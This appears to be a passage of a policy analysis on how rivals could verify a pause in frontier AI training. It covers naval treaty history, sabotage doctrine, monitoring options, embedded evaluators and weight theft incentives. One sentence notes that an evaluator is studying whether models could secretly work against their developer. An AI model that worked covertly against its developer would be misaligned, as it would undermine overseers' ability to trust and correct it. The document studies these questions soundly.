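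Governments relied on spies and newspapers because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about any new one. France's delegation said it was difficult to prepare a dockyard and lay a keel without the world knowing. In the model's terms, λ was low and τ was high. The limits held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave and then left openly, so better spying would not have saved the deal.

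The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but reached no agreement. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Spies could count aircraft, but they could not tell how many a country would have a few months into a war. Inspection could have helped, since Britain and France thought Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked. But Britain did not want foreigners to see how few war supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". It had guaranteed France's security against Germany in 1925, and inspectors would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth.

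Spies also had trouble checking the weight of warships. They could report that a cruiser was under construction but could not weigh it. Several navies built cruisers over the 10,000-ton treaty limit. Japan's Myoko class exceeded it, and Italy's Zara class did so by more than 1,000 tons. The British found out that one of the Italian ships, the *Gorizia*, was well over the limit when an explosion in 1936 forced it into their dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs, which gave them physical access to it.

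The Admiralty accepted in 1932 that it might miss small excesses, but thought they hardly mattered because a "large excess would be readily detected". Even that may have been too optimistic. After the treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, Japan built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons, the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, behind screens. Foreign navies knew Japan was building battleships, but American intelligence underestimated their size and their guns well into the war. Japan was not cheating, since no treaty limited the ships by then, but the case shows that a determined navy could hide a very large excess.

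AI development is more like aircraft production than battleship building, because a developer can switch chips from serving customers to training much as a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar importance. If two governments wanted an AI limit they could police by spying alone, a halt in building large data centres would come closest to the naval treaties, but it would leave both sides free to train on the chips they already had.

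Some American analysts take a different lesson from the naval treaties. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking to Beijing but warns that the Washington Naval Treaty also began with talks. It opposes enforceable limits on AI because other countries could use them to catch up with the United States. That objection would apply even if every limit were easy to verify.

### Where an AI pause does not fit the model

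In the model, the rival never accuses a side that is complying. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a side that keeps its word may still be punished. The imaginary technician described earlier has a 50% chance of detecting secret work and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If he reports every month and the rival ends the deal at the first alarm, an honest deal has a 46% chance of ending within a year.

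If the rival waited for a second, equally good source to confirm the alarm, the chance of ending an honest deal within a year would fall to about 3%. But the chance of detecting real cheating would also fall, from 50% to 25%. That is below the 29% needed in the example even when secret work has only a 10% chance of success.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that success becomes public at once, because a state with a new weapon will want its rival to know about it to drive a harder bargain. An AI developer might instead keep a powerful new model secret and use it, for example, to speed up its own research. If it could do this while still receiving the deal's rewards, only detection would end the deal. The rival would then need a detection chance of about 0.36 instead of 0.29 when secret work has a 10% chance of success, and 0.76 instead of 0.71 when it has a 20% chance.

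Another difficulty is that the pausing side may be a company. In the model, the side that decides whether to cheat also receives the reward for complying and the punishment for cheating. If OpenAI paused and China responded by easing its pressure on the United States in a trade dispute, most of the reward would go to people who don't decide what OpenAI trains. If the company cheated, the US government could suffer much of the punishment. Daley points out that chip makers, cloud providers and intelligence agencies would also have to carry out much of any agreement, and that each has its own secrets and incentives.

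Finally, Coe and Vaynman assume that the side being watched would do the work without a deal. They set aside cases where it would not, because no deal is needed then. OpenAI's September pause looks like such a case. The company stopped for its own security reasons, and no public evidence suggests that China had offered anything in return. While OpenAI was repairing its safeguards, it may have felt little temptation to resume that a rival would need to deter. Beijing could have learned through spying whether the pause was real, but the spying did not keep OpenAI paused.

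That would change if a government asked a developer to stay paused after the developer thought it had solved its own problem. The developer would then be giving up work it wanted to do, and the rival would have to offer the developer or its government enough in return. None of the pauses announced in 2026 reached that stage.

### Sabotage as the punishment

Detecting a rival's cheating deters it only if the state that detects it responds. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that state can race, impose sanctions, support the other government's opponents or attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

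The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no major power would let a rival build an AI strong enough to dominate it. A threatened state would watch the project and sabotage it if it became alarmed. Spies or hackers might begin by covertly spoiling a training run. If that failed, the state could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and eventually bomb the building. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. On this view, no state would gain by rushing ahead, because all would expect sabotage.

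Sabotage needs no agreement, so a rival could threaten it against a developer that only claimed to have paused. It could also help a deal hold once one is reached, because damaging a secret project lowers its chance of success in each period. In the example, lowering that chance from 20% to 10% cuts the detection chance the rival needs from 0.71 to 0.29.

Critics doubt that states could monitor each other well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. They might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake ordinary progress for a dangerous project and attack it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence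 threatens retaliation after a visible attack, while sabotage would have to come before the danger was obvious, based on intelligence that the other side would dispute.

These objections are even stronger for a pause. A state that acts on a false alarm would sabotage a competitor that has stopped, and would probably end the pause. The threat of sabotage also gives every developer a reason to harden its networks and scatter or hide its machines, which would make its next pause harder to check. A developer that found a foreign hacker in its network would have to fear sabotage as well as theft.

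Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have so far been unsuccessful, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Iran's facilities were much easier to find than a secret training run would be, though AI equipment may be more fragile.

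A government that planned to attack data centres might prefer not to say so. When Shapira asked whether the United States should have bombs ready for data centres that "go rogue", Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI replied that "certain things don't have to be said". But a secret threat does little to deter anyone, which is partly why Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to make clear how they would escalate.

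### What a rival may do if it believes the pause

Another possible drawback of good intelligence is that a rival may correctly conclude that a pause is real and decide to use it to catch up.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found a related problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The less careful the winner is, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. They concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

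A small example shows how more information can raise the risk of disaster. Two teams each have a skill somewhere between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and choose a level of care from 0, which makes disaster certain, to 1, which removes the risk. Each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's skill, not even its own, both do best by taking full care, and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own skill, the average risk is about 33%. If each also knows the other's skill, the average risk is about 42%.

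The last increase in risk comes from close races. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead can't take much care, because a rival that takes none could overtake it. Knowing that it is far ahead lets a team be as careful as it likes, but in the example this reduces risk by less than the close races add.

Later work makes the result look less general. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that such information can raise or lower the risk, depending on the conditions of the race. The 2013 model also cannot represent a pause directly, because it gives the teams only one decision and no way to stop. It still suggests that the value of confirming a pause depends on how far apart the two sides are. A rival far behind might relax a little, while one nearly level might see a chance to win and cut corners.

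In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in AI talks with China in 2024, described two ways Beijing might react to American companies' call for a slowdown. If Chinese leaders took AI safety seriously, they would see the call as a warning about their own systems, which he said were only a few months behind. But they might also see an opportunity, and keep selling their models around the world while the Americans argued about safety. He believes some Chinese researchers take the risks more seriously than they did in 2024, so the first reaction is possible.

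Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both states. If so, a confirmed pause should encourage the rival to slow down too. But a shared interest in restraint doesn't make a deal possible to verify. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides would gain from a deal but still fail to reach one if neither can see enough of what the other is doing.

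### Why a treaty is unlikely to take over from spying

If spying alone is too weak, the obvious alternative is a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other.

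Gladstone AI asked arms control negotiators about the prospects for a treaty and published the results in 2026 as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it, which takes a two-thirds majority. He expects Trump to deal directly with Xi instead, after an AI disaster. Negotiators know how hard treaties are to conclude, but their experience is with a different technology, and a serious accident could change what senators will accept.

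Beijing has its own reasons to refuse. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". People who attended the 2024 talks told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls.

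Chinese scepticism about arms control predates the debate over AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* traces it partly to the view that such negotiations weakened the Soviet Union. China has also never had an equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements, on a hotline and a partial test ban, within a year of that crisis, after earlier talks had produced nothing of substance. However, they had kept an unsigned testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961 without first going through such a crisis.

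Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise said in the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* that concrete joint measures "might also need some accident or crisis". He expected the September summit to lead at most to separate steps by each country and perhaps more information sharing.

Some opponents in the United States reject AI arms control altogether, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Nuclear arms control is struggling too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Perry World House thinks rebuilding the old treaty system is unlikely to work with three major nuclear powers instead of two. It is more hopeful about smaller measures on AI and nuclear weapons,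 where worry about AI has already produced some modest cooperation.

If Trump and Xi agreed to a halt in the weeks after a disaster, they would have little time to arrange inspections. In the missile talks of the 1980s, negotiators needed two rounds over seven years to find inspections both sides could accept. Daley recalls that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. An emergency AI halt would probably have to begin as a closed deal, with each government relying on the spies and satellites it already had.

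## Forms of monitoring a pausing side could permit, and what each exposes

A developer that has really paused may want to convince its rivals without waiting for their spies to find out. The developer or its government could make the pause easier to check, for example by not interfering with foreign satellites or by letting outsiders into its facilities. The rivals would then learn more about the pause, and usually about other things as well.

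### Limiting what a monitor collects

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, identifies three factors that affect when new monitoring technology makes arms control easier. One is how much a state can see without the other side's help, because the more it can see, the more limits the two sides can agree on without admitting inspectors. Concealment also matters, but it can make arms control easier or harder, since a state can use the same methods to hide cheating or to protect secrets unrelated to the deal.

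Her third factor is "demonstrable control" over the information collected. The watched side must be able to limit what a monitor collects and confirm that it collected nothing else. Vaynman compares a fixed camera with a human inspector. The two sides can agree on the camera's resolution and where it points. They can also agree where the inspector goes and how long he stays, but they can't stop him from turning his head, and confiscating his notes doesn't show what he remembers. The watched side also can't easily limit or confirm what a secret or poorly understood sensor collects, so it may accept an old, familiar device more readily than a better new one.

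Daley wants AI monitoring to meet a similar requirement, which he calls filterability. The evidence that a developer is complying should be separable from its secrets, and the developer should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A weekly statement that no training run had exceeded a certain size might meet this requirement, but a copy of the developer's list of computing jobs would not. Daley doubts it is enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they see, and says nobody knows whether monitoring AI chips can meet the requirement when the other side is a hostile state.

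### A promise not to obstruct satellites

Under the least intrusive option, nobody enters the developer's sites. The host state promises not to jam or blind the rival's satellites, and the developer promises not to hide its data centres from them. Vaynman points out that this monitoring creates no new threat to the watched side, because the satellites were already taking pictures. But the pictures show little about a pause unless the developer has promised to stop construction. The main benefit would be some reassurance that nobody had hidden what the satellites could otherwise see.

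A developer could easily do more by announcing a pause before it starts and a restart on the day it happens. OpenAI did neither in September and October. Such announcements would let a rival that was already metering a site's electricity compare the readings from before and after.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, contains a draft treaty with a non-interference promise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. The draft borrows the monitoring clauses of the 1972 ABM Treaty but, unlike that treaty, defines national technical means. The definition covers satellites, aircraft and heat sensors, as well as signals interception and cyber operations.

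A promise not to interfere with monitoring is much harder to keep if it covers cyber operations. A satellite can photograph a building without its owner's help, but a hacker needs a flaw in the network. If Chinese hackers were checking compliance with a training ban from inside OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used, China could call the fix interference. OpenAI would reply that it had to keep criminals out. The draft protects only collection that is consistent with international law, and lawyers disagree about whether computer intrusion is. The two governments would probably end up arguing as Washington and Moscow did over telemetry. A promise limited to satellites would be easier to keep, though it would protect less monitoring.

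### Protected whistleblowers and staff interviews

The MIRI draft would protect anyone who, in good faith, reported a violation to the treaty organisation or to any member state. Employers could not punish whistleblowers or enforce non-disclosure agreements against them, and governments could not prosecute them. Member states would offer them and their families asylum and safe travel. An engineer in San Francisco could tell Beijing about a secret training run without going to prison, which is far more than any whistleblower law offers today. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, but they report to European authorities. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but warned that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

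Their draft also lets the United States and China interview each other's researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Interviewers could realistically reach a good share of those hundreds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a developer's 300 key researchers are secretly breaking a pause. If a rival interviews 30 of the 300 at random, it has about an 89% chance of interviewing at least one of the 20.

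This is better than depending on a source who happens to be an ordinary engineer and knows nothing. But the person picked still has to reveal something, and the draft allows an official from the home state to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The official's presence would also discourage candour.

An interviewer could learn a lot besides whether training had stopped. A researcher who explains what she is no longer doing may reveal how her team trains its models. The rival's intelligence service would also learn who the key people were and which of them seemed unhappy. Using agreed written questions would help, but as with Vaynman's human inspector, nobody can show what the interviewer learned.

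Staff may be afraid to talk even to outsiders whom their employer has invited. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees this nervous about talking to an American non-profit would be unlikely to talk freely to a Chinese official.

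### Reports from chips and attached devices

A rival could learn more from the machines themselves. The MIRI draft lists several methods that the treaty organisation could combine. Sensors outside the chips would measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what jobs the chips had run, and monitors would rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. Eventually, features built into the chips would record how the chips were used and allow the treaty's governing council to switch them off.

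A monitor can spot-check a developer's account of how it used its chips by rerunning some of the jobs. If the developer had falsely described 1% of the hours its chips worked, a monitor that reran 300 randomly chosen hours would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one falsely described hour. However, the rerun would require the same code, data and model weights that the developer had used, which are what the developer most wants to protect. The monitor would see them unless the rerun took place on a sealed machine that both sides trusted.

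All of these methods require the two sides to agree on what counts as training. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring and approval for those above 10²². It would limit further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect to 10²³. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

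A paused developer could use the approach without signing the treaty. If OpenAI had promised in September to run no training job above a stated number of FLOP, instead of naming only its "most capable models", outsiders would at least have known what to check.

Such a threshold would not cover the September halt in tool use. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. A developer could fit slow cables in one of its data centres, and a monitor could check them without seeing any code. This check would pass Vaynman's test quite well. It would show that those chips could not do a large training run, but they could still run agents that did AI research.

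More detailed reports would expose more. Daley notes that a monitor might learn how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even a series of simple totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. This risk is smaller during a complete pause, because a weekly report of "no large training" reveals little until training resumes, which is what the rival wants to know. A partial pause is harder to monitor, since the rival would want to know what the remaining jobs were for.

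Power meters and cameras are available now, but chips that can report on themselves reliably to a hostile state are not. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be ready in months. They think adding devices to existing chips could take a year or two if monitors already knew where the chips were. Until then, monitors would rely on on-site inspectors or require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification tools for countries that distrust each other. They favour preparing to slow AI development but are not sure that slowing it would be worthwhile.

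### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators were already working inside American AI companies by late 2026. Amodei had proposed this in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Evaluators would have continuing access similar to an employee's, and could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was following its claimed practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic promised to make their access permanent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Later in September, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included independent evaluation.

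Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more open of the two companies'. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams have, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic employees may share almost anything with them except customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

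In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Each evaluator gets what its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and partly trained models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

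A rival government could read the published reports, but they might not show whether a pause was real. Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether the company would notice. Beijing could not learn from this whether OpenAI had stopped training. A report on four months of work could also appear long after an 11-day pause was over. To check a pause, a rival would want information about compute and training, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive.

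The companies could fix some of this fairly easily by letting METR publish a short weekly statement during a pause, saying which training jobs it had looked for, which systems it could see and whether it had found anything. This would reveal no model designs and very little about research. If METR had to remove something, it could say how much the removal weakened its conclusion. None of the published terms mentions such a statement.

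Persuading a rival that the evaluators were honest would be harder, because the companies choose them and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is funding the work directly, although the two already have a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

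Beijing also has political reasons to distrust the scheme, since Amodei supports tighter limits on China's access to chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". A Chinese official who agrees is unlikely to accept that an American company has paused on the word of an evaluator the company chose.

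The official should still give the report some weight. METR has published unflattering findings about OpenAI's security, and its reputation would suffer badly if it covered up a false pause. An unfavourable report would be especially persuasive, because the company would have preferred that it not be published. A favourable report would be some evidence that the pause was real, but only at that company.

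Evaluators create a security risk too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes the companies' fear that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from assessing another company at the same time. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit the same six people. One source told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. Daley hopes monitoring can avoid this overlap, but in this arrangement people settle it case by case, by arguing over what to remove.

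### Foreign inspectors with broad access

A rival government would be most likely to believe its own inspectors. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposed Whole-Lab Inspection, under which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggested the idea. Inspectors could walk around laboratories and data centres and question staff. They could read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything.

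The companies already have most of the necessary systems. According to AI Frontiers, most companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they keep logs of experiments and computing jobs. An inspector checking a pause could start with the jobs using the most compute, identify the models involved, ask the engineers about them and then visit the machines. AI agents could search the rest of the records for anything suspicious. Of the options here, only this kind of inspection would let a foreign government check every part of OpenAI's September pause for itself, including the halt in tool use.

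Inspectors would also need to find undeclared laboratories. Under the proposal, auditors would use chip makers' production and sales records to compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared projects, then look for the rest using satellite pictures and electricity data. The estimates of untraced chips suggest that this would make a very large hidden project unlikely but could miss a smaller one.

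The inspectors would also see almost everything else. AI Frontiers compares them to the Russian and American inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors could count a warhead without learning how it worked. An inspector who reads a developer's code and messages learns how the developer builds its models and where its computer systems are weak. The proposal suggests that if one country refused or withdrew access, the other could slow it down through export controls or by sabotaging its training runs. Months of inspecting the rival's developers would prepare a country well for that sabotage.

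The MIRI draft treaty would let foreign inspectors in too, but for narrower purposes. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP, in writing and on site. A state could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the treaty's council would have to approve unanimously. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Once an inspection was approved, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

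Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, based on their existing intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think neither government would accept conclusions it had not reached from its own analysis, which seems right. But the treaty organisation would pass both efforts everything it received or produced, unfiltered, which is nearly the opposite of Daley's filterability.

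The treaty organisation could also ask for copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. Read literally, the two provisions together would give each government the other's model weights. Other clauses call for strong security and protection of secrets, and new models trained legally under the treaty would be fairly small, so exposing their weights might be tolerable. Accepting the same terms for a paused developer's best existing model would be much less tolerable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI.

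### Whether better analysis makes agreement easier

Daley thinks new technology could make monitoring a pause riskier for the watched side. AI tools can find signs of cheating in records too large for people to read, but they can also extract secrets from records that looked harmless. A rival might combine chip reports with job advertisements, published research and satellite pictures to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better tools, so the watched side has to allow for both present and future analysis when it decides what to share.

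Daley expects a vicious circle to follow. A country that fears what a rival could infer shares less. The rival becomes less sure that the country is complying, and opponents of the deal in the rival's capital use the doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

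His example comes from the debate over a nuclear test ban. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens the shock waves that instruments detect. Opponents of a ban assumed that cheats could do this easily, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. The physics limited what either side could plausibly claim but did not determine how much risk was acceptable. Critics of an AI pause could argue similarly about a training run split among many small sites.

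Vaynman had reached a similar conclusion in 2021. She judged that small satellites would make arms control agreements more likely, but that using AI for monitoring would make them less likely. This was mainly because states would keep their analysis software secret, so the monitored side couldn't tell what the software revealed, and because AI would help cheaters produce convincing fakes.

Daley's circle is plausible, but countries can avoid it by asking for less access, as American negotiators did in the missile talks of the 1980s. Daley proposes similar remedies. He wants experts to test how much each monitoring method leaks when someone repeats the same question or combines the answers with other data. He also wants them to test ways of cheating in advance, so that opponents can't present each one as a new discovery. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification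 tasks, though none involved a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.

AI Frontiers published a different answer two weeks before Daley's article. It accepts that privacy-preserving devices are not ready, since a state could fake the jobs its chips report, extract secret keys from the hardware or alter data with a laser. Still, it argues that human inspectors with broad access could verify a slowdown now. It also argues that rivals can already steal most trade secrets. Staff change jobs and post ideas on company message boards, and some could be bribed or coerced. Hackers can also get in through software and hardware suppliers.

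Vaynman's framework only partly supports Whole-Lab Inspection. Both sides understand what human inspectors can do, so neither has to worry about a secret sensor. But nobody can control what inspectors remember, and these inspectors would read almost everything. Whole-Lab Inspection therefore doesn't keep the developer's secrets separate from the evidence of a pause. It makes sense only if the secrets are worth less than the reassurance, or if they have already leaked.

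Inspectors would reveal little new to a rival that can already read a developer's internal records, but that rival could probably check the pause without them. A rival that has been kept out would learn much more from inspection, both about the pause and about everything else. OpenAI's security overhaul in September presumably made it harder for rivals to read its records. Even so, giving up some secrets might do little harm, since research ideas spread when people change jobs. Weights and detailed knowledge of a network's defences do not spread that way, and inspectors would not need copies of either to check a list of training jobs.

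### Who has to agree

A developer can permit some kinds of monitoring by itself, but most need the host state's consent as well.

| Form of monitoring | What the developer must agree to | What the host state must agree to | Does it exist for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobstructed satellites | Not hiding its sites | Not interfering with satellites | Satellites already watch AI sites, but the US and China have made no such promise |
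| Whistleblowers and interviews | Making staff available and lifting non-disclosure agreements, unless the law already requires it | Not prosecuting people who talk to a rival | Some protection for reports to domestic authorities; none for reports to a rival |
| Chip reports and devices | Access to its machines and job records | Sending the results to a foreign government | Meters and company logs exist; secure reporting to a rival does not |
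| Embedded evaluators | Access for evaluators it has chosen | Usually nothing, if they are domestic | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Foreign inspectors | Access to staff, records and machines | Entry for the inspectors and permission to see sensitive technology | No |

If a developer rents its chips, the data centre's owner might also have to approve any device attached to them, and could refuse because other customers use the same building.

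A developer may need its own government's permission to admit a rival's inspectors. Scher and colleagues explain that American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An American company that wanted to prove its pause to Beijing might need a government licence before a Chinese inspector could look at its systems. A Chinese company would presumably need Beijing's approval to admit American inspectors.

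A government can require its companies to accept monitoring they don't want. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with it. But President Trump has rejected international regulation of AI and seems unlikely to ask for a similar law. For now, an American developer acting alone can probably do no more than let independent evaluators in and allow them to publish what they find about the pause.

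## Whether permitted monitoring would reduce the incentive to steal model weights

A government that hacks into a paused AI developer to check on the pause may also be able to steal its model weights. If the developer offered an easier way to check, such as published reports from outside evaluators, the government would have one less reason to break in. Openness about a pause can therefore help protect the weights, but only against some thieves, and a pause that everyone believes in may make the weights more worth stealing.

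### Two reasons for one break-in

Let *C* be what a rival government would gain from a copy of the weights. Let *V*, which had another meaning in Coe and Vaynman's condition, be what it would gain by learning whether the pause is real. *K* is the expected cost of breaking in, including the risk that the host state finds out and retaliates. If permitted monitoring already supplies a share *m* of what the rival wants to know about the pause, breaking in pays when

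*C* + (1 − *m*)*V* > *K*

The formula is only an illustration, and these numbers are invented. Suppose the rival will break in only if what it would gain is worth more than 7, and it values the model at 5 and the information at 4. Without monitoring, the break-in is worth 9, so the rival goes ahead. If monitoring supplies three-quarters of the information, the break-in is worth 6 and the rival stays out. Removing most of the need for information is enough because neither the model nor the information would justify a break-in alone.

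With these values of *V* and *K*, monitoring changes the decision only if the model is worth between 3 and 6 to the rival. A rival that valued the model at 8 would break in either way, since the break-in would be worth 12 without monitoring and 9 with it, and one that valued the model at 2 would stay out in both cases. Even perfect monitoring would raise the upper limit of that range only to 7, the cost of the break-in.

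Some governments might want the information badly enough to break in for that alone. Monitoring could keep them out as well, and this may be the best argument for it as a way to protect the weights, because an intruder who came to check has already done much of the work of stealing them. Suppose that 5 of the 7 goes to getting into the network and 2 to finding and copying the weights. A rival that valued the information at 6 and the model at 3 would break in to check, and would then copy the weights because they were worth more than the extra 2. It would not have broken in for the model alone, since 3 is less than the full 7. If monitoring supplied three-quarters of the information, this rival would have no reason to break in.

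The formula also assumes that the same organisation wants both the model and the information. A government may want to know about the pause while an AI company in the same country wants the model. If the company arranges its own theft, its *V* is close to zero, so monitoring would do little to discourage the theft. The assumption is more realistic if one intelligence service collects for both the government and the country's companies, as a large state's service may do.

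Soviet agencies kept stealing Western technology long after Moscow had accepted American reconnaissance satellites and launched its own. Moscow could use satellites to count American missiles but not to get their designs, so better monitoring did not replace that kind of spying.

### How a believable pause could make theft pay again

Monitoring can affect the need for information, the value of the model, and the cost of the break-in. The table starts from the original values and changes one or two at a time. Every row after the first assumes that monitoring supplies three-quarters of the information.

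| Situation | Value of the model (*C*) | Information still missing ((1 − *m*)*V*) | Cost (*K*) | Does a break-in pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 4 | 7 | Yes, by 2 |
| Monitoring, with nothing else changed | 5 | 1 | 7 | No, by 1 |
| Stolen model stays at the frontier longer | 6.5 | 1 | 7 | Yes, by 0.5 |
| Access makes theft easier | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | Yes, by 0.5 |
| Longer at the frontier and easier theft | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Yes, by 2 |
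| Longer at the frontier, but less need for a hedge | 5.5 | 1 | 7 | No, by 0.5 |

A stolen model loses value as developers build better ones. Suppose a copy is worth 1.25 a month while it matches the best available model, and a better model normally overtakes it after four months. That gives the original value of 5. A pause of about five weeks would delay the better model and raise the value to 6.5, making the break-in worthwhile again. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September would raise it only to about 5.5. With these numbers, a pause has to last more than about 24 days to undo the benefit of monitoring.

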